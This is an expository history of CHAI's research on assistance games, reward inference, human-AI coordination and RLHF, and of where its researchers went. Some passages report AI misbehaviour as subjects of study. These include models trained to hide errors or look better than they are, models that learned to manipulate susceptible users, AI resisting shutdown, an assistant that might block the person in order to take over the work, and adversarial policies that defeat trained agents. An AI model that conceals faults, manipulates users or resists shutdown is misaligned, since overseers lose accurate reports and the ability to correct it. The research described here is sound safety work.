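Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for demonstrators without noise, but when the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than either learning method. Since real people are noisy, the results support learning more strongly than the researchers concluded. But no real person took part, and few people would give a robot 8,000 demonstrations.

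The method needed the assumption of near-optimality. When the planner and the rewards were trained together from a random start, the program earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on rearranged maps, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from the near-optimality assumption. It had learned how the demonstrator behaved but almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, as the impossibility result would suggest.

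A known bias can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the robot learns nothing about the preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach the reward they prefer, so the robot can infer the preference, provided it models the person as an optimist.

### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

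The assistance game works best when the person teaches the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They compare a person who teaches (*pedagogic*) with one who simply does the task (*literal*).

Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, its probability that grass is forbidden rises to 0.67. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability rises to 1. That certainty is wrong if grass is allowed and the person was literal and happened to take the pavement.

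Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the pedagogic one, R₀ and R₁ the robots that expect them, and U the score that person and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds in the best possible way to the person it expects. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person is defined as someone who does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person, even if their teaching isn't perfect.

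They then used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The participants crossed a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either harmless or subtracted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score, while others also earned money for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration.

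As the theorem predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it treated literal people as teachers than when it treated teachers as literal. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That was still better than the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

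A more accurate model of the teachers, which mixed the two kinds of behavior, did not help the robot either. Milli and Dragan use a small made-up dataset to show that a model can predict behavior better and yet be worse for inferring preferences. In a household version of their example, three observations come from people who prefer a clean kitchen and six from people who prefer a clean study. The kitchen group puts the robot in the kitchen twice and leaves it in the hall once. The study group puts it in the study four times and leaves it in the hall twice. Under a model that gets these proportions right, both groups use the hall a third of the time, so a robot left in the hall learns nothing about which room the person prefers. Under a worse model, people who prefer the study use the hall two thirds of the time. A robot left in the hall then infers that the person is twice as likely to prefer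 the study as the kitchen, which happens to match the three hall observations.

The worse model gives the better answer here because the robot starts by wrongly assuming that the two preferences are equally common, and the model's error cancels that one. With the right starting belief, the accurate model would also give odds of two to one. The example shows that improving one part of a robot's model can make its conclusions worse, not that accurate models are bad for inference in general.

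### Noticing that no explanation fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for robots to recognize when none of their candidate rewards fits, for instance because the person cares about a feature the robot lacks. Borrowing an idea from research on predicting how pedestrians move, the researchers had the robot estimate β along with the weights instead of keeping β fixed. If the person looks almost random even under the best weights, the robot takes this as a sign that its list of features is incomplete. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights so that the robot could not confuse it with β.

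That calculation is too slow while someone is pushing a robot arm, so for pushes they used a shortcut. The arm compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is proportional to

1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Suppose a person pushes with a force of 5 units and the cup comes down. If lowering it that far required at least 4.9 units, the estimate is about 1, and the person was probably trying to lower the cup. If 1 unit would have been enough, the estimate is only 0.04, and the person probably lowered the cup by accident while trying to do something else. The arm converts the estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has a weight for, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers had set. The lower this probability, the less the arm changes its weights.

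Twelve people tested the method on an arm carrying a cup that was too high or at the wrong angle. When the arm lacked the feature they were correcting, the method led to significantly lower regret than learning from every push, but the two approaches did about equally well when the arm had the feature. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the method, but they did not find that the arm understood the task better. That makes sense, because the method stops the arm from learning the wrong thing but gives it no information about what the person wanted.

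The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. In a separate test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but distance from the body was not among its features. From one starting position, the arm correctly had little confidence in any explanation. From another, some of the paths also stayed away from a laptop, and the arm assigned high confidence to the laptop as the explanation. Low confidence can also occur when the arm has the right feature. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the best path under the arm's formula dropped straight down, so a single demonstration looked like poor work. Combining all twelve demonstrations resolved that case.

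Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that doubts its model could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on. The Berkeley paper on obedience had recommended nearly the opposite of dismissal, which was that a robot should keep following orders when it finds its model lacking. Ignoring a push may be fine when it only concerns the height of a coffee cup, but it is a poor default because the person may have noticed a danger that the robot can't represent.

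### Counting similar paths

The noisily rational formula can also go wrong when the robot has the right features, because it treats every path as a separate option. If a person can go left or right around an obstacle and both ways are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person's situation has barely changed. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a problem of this kind in 1960.

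Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other path)

Here s is high when two paths have nearly the same features, and the sum includes the path itself. In the example, the left path has a weight of 1 and each of the three right-hand paths has a weight of 1/3, so the probability of going left stays at 0.5.

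They tested this online with 77 people. Some saw one good path on each side, and the rest saw one on the left and three on the right. In the first group 47.5% went left, compared with 41% in the second. For the second group, the usual formula had predicted 23% and the new one 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the usual formula's prediction but not from the new one's. However, only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate error in the new formula.

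The change also affects what a robot learns. Under the usual formula, it learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from an unusual one. With a real robot arm, the researchers had to approximate the set of possible paths with a random sample, so they checked whether different samples led to the same conclusions. In a task where people steered a cup away from a laptop, the new formula gave more consistent results for single demonstrations when the samples had up to 100 paths, but not when they were larger. When the researchers combined the demonstrations of all twelve participants, the usual formula was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could measure only whether the results were consistent, not whether they were correct.

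### Cooking with a stranger

By 2019, programs that trained by playing against copies of themselves had beaten expert humans at Go and several video games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent gains when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. But an agent that counts on a perfect partner can score less than it expects when the partner makes a mistake. In a matching example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

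The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks kept getting in each other's way, and others required a shared plan. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a simple model to imitate how people played. One agent then learned to cook with this model as its partner. A second trained with copies of itself, and a third with a small population of other agents.

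The second and third agents scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with a stand-in for a human player, which the researchers had trained on separate recordings. The agent that had trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in.

Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, and in some kitchens a person playing with it scored higher than two people playing together. The researchers had excluded 41 games, including many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When those games were included, its lead over the agent trained with copies of itself just missed significance (p = 0.06), but its lead over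 the population-trained agent remained significant.

The games suggest why training with copies worked badly. In one kitchen, the agent trained that way used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and sometimes led and sometimes followed. Real people, unlike the stand-in, learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt, which probably explains why the differences between the agents were smaller than in simulation.

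The human model was crude, and in two kitchens it imitated people very poorly. How much that matters depends on how the agent uses the model. Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned each move by predicting its partner's. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but with a slightly wrong one it got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing. They acknowledged that the agent trained with the human model might have benefited from its partner's erratic behavior rather than its resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely, because population training was supposed to bring the same benefit and had not.

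As Carroll and colleagues acknowledged, researchers in human-robot interaction had already accepted that robots should not expect people to act optimally. Their paper added a test of this in deep reinforcement learning and a game that others could use. *BCR-DRL* (2024) calls *Overcooked* a standardized benchmark, and still uses imitations of human players in place of people.

Later work has made some of these failures less severe. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. One agent, trained to cope with several conventions, scored higher with these players than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). This supports the idea that varied training can make up for some ignorance about people. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) aims to help the person adapt instead,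 by showing the agent's predicted moves on the screen. *CooT* (2025) works toward agents that adjust to a new partner during play, which Carroll and colleagues had proposed as a next step.

None of this helps the agent learn what its partner wants if the partner wants something other than a high score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a varied pool of skilled partners ignored this and added onions to the tomato soup, which made it worthless. The paper proposes including partners with unusual tastes in the training pool, even when those tastes lower the score. But a player who avoids onions may instead have misread the orders, and the moves can look the same. The designers decide which of these explanations the agent will consider when they choose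 its training partners. That choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said behavior could not supply.

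## Where the researchers and their methods went

Of nine researchers who worked at or with the center, four went on to work mainly on AI safety (Dragan, Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Adam Gleave, a former PhD student there). Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy stayed in robotics. Abbeel now leads research on large AI models at Amazon, and Milli turned to social media. The listings for Gleave, Bajcsy, Sadigh and Milli are undated or from 2023, so their jobs may have changed since.

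### Safety work at Google DeepMind

An undated profile from FAR.AI, a safety research organization, lists Dragan as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley. Dragan probably took the Google DeepMind post between October 2023 and August 2024. When Dragan spoke at Berkeley on October 4, 2023, Brown's *AI agents that do what we want* listed only university affiliations, including CHAI. Longterm Wiki, a secondary site, names Dragan as a co-author of the Google DeepMind safety team's August 2024 update.

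In the Berkeley talk, Dragan applied lessons from robotics to language models. She recalled that roboticists had once focused on getting a robot to finish its task at all, and had given it a simplified objective that a program could optimize.

Dragan's doubts about human-level AI arriving soon did not rule out a career in safety. Dragan expressed those doubts in a statement to the Future of Life Institute, but also argued there that current ways of designing AI fail to prevent side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools.

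Shah's start at DeepMind is harder to date. CHAI's *Rohin Shah* gives the years of the PhD as 2014 to 2020 and has Shah joining DeepMind's technical safety team afterwards. By December 4, 2025, when Wiblin recorded an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment there. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.)

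In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. For years the team preferred conceptual work that might apply to superintelligence and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because today's models may be similar to the ones that will soon speed up AI research.

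Much of the team's work concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Many researchers had dismissed this text as an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that it is unreliable mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to reason in writing. When a task is hard enough to require it, monitoring the text should provide useful information.

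They do not mention assistance games or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The closest work to IRL in their summary is research on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals. The team proved that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, and that an observer can identify these agents' implicit beliefs from behavior without assuming they are highly rational. Researchers are now studying machines in the way the Berkeley robots studied people. When one model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, the team traced the behavior to ambiguous instructions.

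### University research, robots and Amazon

Hadfield-Menell's change of subject has also lasted. His MIT page lists him as an associate professor working on AI alignment, including the internal workings of models, learning from human feedback, and ways for society to oversee AI. His Algorithmic Alignment Group is still part of MIT's Embodied Intelligence Group. The 2025 papers on his group's *Research* page deal with deepfake videos, the risks of models with downloadable weights, and tests of cultural alignment. Bobu, who had earlier worked on robot arms that detect when their own models may be wrong, co-wrote one of the papers, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*.

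Russell (2023) reports in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* that Gleave went to FAR.AI, then a new AI safety research company, and that Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Gleave had helped find a simple way to beat superhuman Go programs, using a strategy that Russell says "no human would fall for".

CHAI's *People* lists Sadigh as an assistant professor at Stanford and Fisac as one at Princeton. Fisac, who worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before joining Princeton, is the clearest example of a roboticist who kept safety as a theme. CHAI reports his view that robots will be safer if they win their users' cooperation instead of guarding against their indifference, and he was still publishing on assistance games in 2026. Sadigh's and Bajcsy's job titles do not show how much of their current research concerns safety.

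The same list has Milli as a postdoc at Cornell Tech. Milli wrote about the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm with Micah Carroll, who was first author on the *Overcooked* paper. That work is outside robotics but concerns a familiar problem, that a system optimizing for engagement may not give people what they want.

Abbeel, who had co-founded the robotics company Covariant, joined Amazon in 2024. According to GeekWire, Amazon had licensed Covariant's technology and hired its team. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Abbeel would lead Amazon's frontier model research. In the memo Amazon published, Jassy cited Abbeel's expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning and said Abbeel would keep working with the robotics team. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced the research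 team's Ergo, a model with downloadable weights for software engineering and office work. Amazon promoted its speed, low cost and coding scores.

Better ways of learning what people want also make AI more useful and easier to sell, so a researcher like Abbeel could help develop them without making safety a career.

Dragan and Hadfield-Menell made the most lasting moves from robotics into safety, and both had begun working on the question of objectives before the center opened. Nine well-known researchers are not a fair sample of everyone who passed through the center, and people who left research altogether would be less visible.

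### Comparisons and language models

Chatbot developers commonly train their models in three stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes it toward the kind they prefer.

RLHF usually uses a second neural network, the reward model, to score each answer. Training adjusts the scores until the noisily rational formula, applied to the difference between two answers' scores, fits the choices people made. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

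Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used the same formula in 2017 to learn from comparisons between two drives. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, asking people to compare short video clips. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published work that used comparisons to train language models to follow instructions.

The shared formula does not show that either group got the idea from the other. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the noisily rational model to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959, long before either project. The paper's eight researchers, all at Berkeley and including Russell and Dragan, do not credit CHAI with inventing RLHF. For the standard form of the technique, they cite Christiano and Ouyang, not a paper from the center.

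In the two 2017 projects, Sadigh and colleagues chose a few features in advance, while Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to score the clips, so they didn't have to list the features. That made Christiano's method suitable for text, since nobody can list everything that makes an answer good.

The Berkeley researchers had built their robots to remain uncertain about what their users wanted. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this was lost with RLHF, which does not encourage such uncertainty. RLHF usually rewards one highly rated reply at a time, so a model that stops to ask a question may score worse than one that guesses confidently.

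### When approval rewards concealment

Another weakness of RLHF is that people can only approve of what they see. Suppose a coding assistant fixes three of the four faults in a program. In one reply it admits that the fourth remains, and in another it hides the error message so that the program seems to work. If people who don't notice the trick prefer the second reply 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score it one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to hide errors more often.

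Members of the center studied this problem. In 2024, Leon Lang, Russell, Dragan and others analyzed RLHF when raters see only part of what an AI system has done. They proved that under certain conditions it is certain to produce systems that make their performance look better than it is, spend effort on making a good impression, or both. Marcus Williams, Carroll, Dragan and others trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and reported in 2025 that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The models behaved well with everyone else, which made the manipulation hard to detect.

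The center had worked on a related problem in recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing what people like instead of showing them what they already like. In 2022, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan published a method for estimating and penalizing such shifts.

Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind is trying to improve the feedback. In a study of people checking facts in AI output, evidence found by an AI helped them a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy.

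The team has also tried a training method called MONA, in which an overseer approves or rejects each of the model's steps according to where it is likely to lead. The model learns from these judgments and not from the eventual result. Training therefore does not reward a trick that takes several steps to work, even one the overseer would miss. The model can still learn to follow a long plan if the overseer sees why it is useful.

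In an assistance game, the assistant plans over the whole interaction. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the assistant has no reason to deceive the person, because its score depends on what the person really wants rather than on their approval. Their argument holds only if training can measure what the person wants.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a much larger problem than earlier researchers had. Most earlier games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In theirs, a person builds one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block.

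The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break one or do nothing. They share a score, gaining one point for every correct change and losing one for every wrong change. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires much more. The researchers used different houses for training and testing.

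They first built a program to play the person's part. With that program fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a POMDP in which the house plan is hidden. They then tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behavior directly according to rewards. The standard version built none of the house. After they dropped its memory of past moves, changed the reward and added an extra training signal, it built only 7% of the house.

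The researchers think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. If an untrained assistant places the right block 30% of the time, it loses 0.4 points per attempt on average. It loses no points by doing nothing, so it learns to do nothing.

One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn in a footnote that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

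Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a board-game program that simulates possible sequences of moves before choosing its next move. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning. The *Minecraft* assistant is not told what the person will do next or what the finished house should look like, so a neural network estimates both. For every cell, the network gives a probability for each kind of block. The assistant uses these estimates to simulate the results of its possible actions.

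With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair finished more of the house than the person did alone. Turning off the simulation of future moves after training did not change these results. The network seems to have learned what it needed during training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

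### Eight versions of a builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, as Carroll and colleagues found in *Overcooked*. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real people, who had played 18 games in total.

The two programs trained only to earn reward predicted people's moves very badly. The worst of all the programs was one of these, which used a form of PPO that approximates the noisily rational model. It had finished 96% of the house after five minutes, when real people had finished 42%. Programs trained only to imitate people predicted their moves well but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. The researchers chose a combination that starts from imitation and looks ahead for moves that earn reward. It predicted moves nearly as well as the best imitation program and had finished 44% of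 the house after five minutes.

Without data on how people play, the noisily rational formula described them poorly in this game, which has thousands of possible actions and many steps. It may still work for a choice between two drives, where the person can see both options.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways similar to current practice. One learned to predict a builder's moves, much like a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant, which is similar to supervised fine-tuning. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with the chosen simulated person.

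| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but did not test a full version of it. They explain that RLHF usually compares single replies, and that more than half of an assistant's actions in *Minecraft* are movements. A person could hardly say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. This is a fair reason for not testing full RLHF, but the experiment shows only that AssistanceZero beats imitation in this game.

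Real people also found AssistanceZero useful. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four, in random order, were alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They liked how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it would break the others at that height.

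These results show that assistance games can be solved outside toy problems, despite the old complaint that they never could be. They do less to settle the argument between Russell and Yudkowsky about whether anyone can build a machine that works this way in the real world, because in *Minecraft* a computer can check every block against the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task, a second would act as the assistant and learn to help without being told the full task, and a third would judge whether the assistant succeeded. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

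The proposal moves the problem of a wrong objective to the judge. A written task description is a proxy, like a designer's reward function, and hidden tests can miss important faults. The assistant would have less reason to deceive the user, but it might still learn to satisfy the judge without doing what a real user would want.

### The center after ten years

Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI and the National Science Foundation both funded the *AssistanceZero* project, so the center's original idea still had support in 2025. Russell is still the center's director, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by the policy organization ARI.

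CHAI's last published full headcount appears to be from April 2022, when the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty members, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff (CHAI, 2022). Roughly 25 of the researchers were PhD students, the same number as in 2020. According to Russell, the center gained three postdocs, four affiliates and two graduate students over the next year, while four students finished their PhDs.

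Its annual workshop has grown much more, from 30 people in 2017 to about 250 invited for June 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists 15 subjects for posters. One is value alignment, and another covers both assistance games and human-AI collaboration. The rest include language model safety, interpretability, governance, and several ways of proving that software will behave as intended.

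In October 2022 the center held a government-funded workshop on AI whose safety its designers can verify. The 51 participants included specialists in control theory and safety engineering. In his 2023 report, Russell argues that it isn't enough for a system to seem to work, and gives the defeated Go programs as an example of what can go wrong. He also describes extensive advice to governments, including work on how the European Union's AI Act treats recommender systems.

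Robotics is not among the 15 subjects, although the organizers also welcomed posters on other relevant topics.

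## Did the papers reframe an old problem or import a new one?

Most of the center's papers reframed a problem that robotics already had. Roboticists had inferred rewards from behavior for years, and the Berkeley researchers dropped the assumption that a robot can treat its objective as settled. "The Off-Switch Game" imported a problem that writers on advanced AI had posed first. The assistance game was partly a reframing and partly an import. The Berkeley group also wanted mainstream AI researchers to accept the subject and chose their venues accordingly, so a paper's wording doesn't always show why they wrote it.

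### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the papers. What problem do the researchers pose in the introduction? Whom do they cite? Where did they publish, and who paid? Would the main result interest a reader who does not share the long-term concern that AI more capable than people could escape human control or cause catastrophe?

None of these settles the matter alone. Researchers write introductions partly to win over reviewers, and they can cite Bostrom without having taken an idea from him. Answering the question about readers requires judgment, but it is the most relevant one. If a result is useful to someone who builds delivery robots and never thinks about superintelligence, a roboticist had a reason to look for it anyway.

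The table applies the tests to eight papers from 2016 to 2020. The latest, *Adversarial Policies* (2020) by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, is about how trained agents fail and does not involve inferring what anyone wants. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICLR are machine learning conferences, and IJCAI covers AI as a whole.

| Paper | Problem in the introduction | Main sources | Venue | Interesting without long-term concern? |
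|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | A powerful machine with the wrong purpose | Inverse reinforcement learning, teaching, economics; also Wiener and Bostrom | NeurIPS | Yes |
| *The Off-Switch Game*, 2017 | Whether an AI would resist shutdown | Turing, Omohundro, Soares and colleagues | IJCAI | Partly |
| *Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017 | A coffee robot that ignores orders; catastrophic threats | Assistive teleoperation; also Bostrom | IJCAI | Yes |
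| *Inverse Reward Design*, 2017 | An engineer's robot on unexpected terrain | Reward design, inverse reinforcement learning, linguistics | NeurIPS | Yes |
| *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017 | People struggle to demonstrate or score movements | Methods for learning rankings | Robotics: Science and Systems | Yes |
| *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, 2017 | A robot arm carrying a mug too high | Robot control, inverse reinforcement learning | Conference on Robot Learning | Yes |
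| *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019 | A robot that breaks a vase nobody mentioned | Inverse reinforcement learning, proposals for limiting AI side effects | ICLR | Yes |
| *Adversarial Policies*, 2020 | Whether strange behavior alone can defeat a trained agent | Research on fooling image classifiers | ICLR | Yes |

The off-switch game only partly reframed an old problem. A car maker could use its formula to decide when a passenger should be able to override the car, but few engineers in 2017 had a machine that could predict someone reaching for its switch and act on that prediction.

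The papers differ more in their reference lists than in their introductions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 26 works in the assistance-game paper, and only Wiener's essay and Bostrom's book are mainly about the danger of powerful machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 13 works in the off-switch paper, and seven are about whether advanced machines are dangerous or how people could remain able to interrupt them. Those seven include a news article and a think-tank debate from 2015, unusual sources for a technical paper. Bajcsy and colleagues cite 22 works in the paper on pushing a robot arm, and none is about AI safety.

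*Inverse Reward Design* is in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite 24 works, including two on AI safety by other researchers and their own paper on the off switch. They take the term "negative side effect" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They also borrow the example of a video game boat that circles collecting points and never finishes the race.

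Funding does little to distinguish the papers, so the table leaves it out. The assistance-game paper lists the US defense research agency DARPA and a driving research consortium, Berkeley Deep Drive, among its funders, along with the center and the Future of Life Institute. Berkeley Deep Drive also helped pay for the off-switch paper, which is about machines that resist shutdown, as did Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's money for reducing catastrophic risk also supported the robot-arm paper, which is about coffee mugs, alongside funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Air Force's research office.

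### Robotics papers with no advanced AI in them

The papers on driving and robot arms contain very little trace of the center's concern with advanced AI, which suggests that this concern didn't shape all its research. In the abstract of their 2017 paper on comparing drives, for example, Sadigh and colleagues mention only practical reasons for asking people to compare movements.

Sadigh had already been working with Dragan on how people and robots influence each other. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car plan its movements by predicting how a human driver would react. The car blocked two lanes to get drivers to switch to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The optimization produced these signals without anyone programming them, and in a user study the car seemed able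 to influence people's actions as intended.

This paper came out in the same year as the assistance game and also involves a person and a robot who affect each other, but here the robot is a car that acts to get a particular response from a driver, which need not be the response the driver wants. The shared mathematics therefore doesn't show that the researchers shared a concern. Where a roboticist may see a car that handles traffic well, a safety researcher may see a machine that has learned to steer people, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann worried about.

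*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) brings together this driving research and work on robots that hand objects to people, treating both as approximate solutions to a game between a person and a robot. In one approximation, the car inches forward at an intersection to find out whether another driver will let it through. The discussion lists computing time as a limitation, since better models of people make real-time planning harder. It also describes the work as a break with the usual approach to AI, because the robot has to reason about people's mental states. Roboticists could therefore want to change how AI works for reasons unrelated to losing control of it.

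The robot-arm paper is the strongest evidence for this. Bajcsy and colleagues never mention advanced AI or cite the assistance game, although, as in that game, the person in their model knows the true objective and the robot does not. They start from shared autonomy, the field that includes assistive teleoperation. There, the robot guesses which position a person is aiming for, and they extend this to guessing the person's weights on any set of features. Their update rule also matches an older method called maximum margin planning, if the corrected path counts as a new demonstration. They wrote that they were excited to see similar rules emerge from different starting points.

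So in 2017 a group could write about a robot with a hidden objective using only ideas from robotics. The assistance game may still have influenced them, since Dragan was an author of both papers and researchers don't cite everything that has shaped their thinking. Losey and colleagues connected the problem to assistance games only in their later account.

### Losing to an opponent that never stands up

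*Adversarial Policies* does not fit the pattern of the other seven. Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat a trained agent just by behaving strangely in its view, without tampering with its sensors. They tested this in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and an opponent tries to stop it. The runners had learned through self-play, which was supposed to prepare them for all kinds of opponents.

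Gleave and colleagues stopped the runner from learning any further and trained a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's own training. The new opponent never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in odd positions and still won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It won because the runner fell over on seeing it, not because it got in the way. When the researchers hid the opponent's position, the runner did much better, so the information about the opponent had made it fail. The attack was less effective in a game between simpler four-legged bodies.

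Russell and the center's staff saw the result as evidence for a common view at the center, that AI systems that seem reliable may still have serious faults. They also pointed out that control engineers had long studied worst-case performance, and hoped the paper would encourage deep reinforcement learning researchers to do the same. The result matters to anyone who plans to use a trained agent near strangers, whatever they think about superintelligence.

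The paper is still hard to explain as part of a program about inferring what people want, because the runner failed even though its objective was correct. The center had good reason to do this research if it was worried about keeping AI under control, but little reason if it was devoted only to value alignment. A list of methods taken from robotics would not show this link between the research and concerns about control.

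### The case for reframing

Russell and the staff sum up the center's approach in three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain about what that future is, and it treats people's behavior as evidence of their preferences. They contrast this with what they call the standard model of AI, in which the machine has a fixed objective that its designers assume to be complete and correct.

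All three principles were already present in the kitchen assistant that Fern and colleagues built. The Berkeley researchers replaced its short list of possible goals with a general reward function and gave the person a reason to teach. They also argued that AI in general should work this way, a broader claim than anyone had made for the kitchen assistant.

Other papers each changed a single assumption. Engineers had treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance, but Bajcsy and colleagues treated it as information. Designers had treated a written reward function as the definition of the task, but *Inverse Reward Design* treated it as evidence of what the designer meant. A roboticist could understand either change without having read about AI risk.
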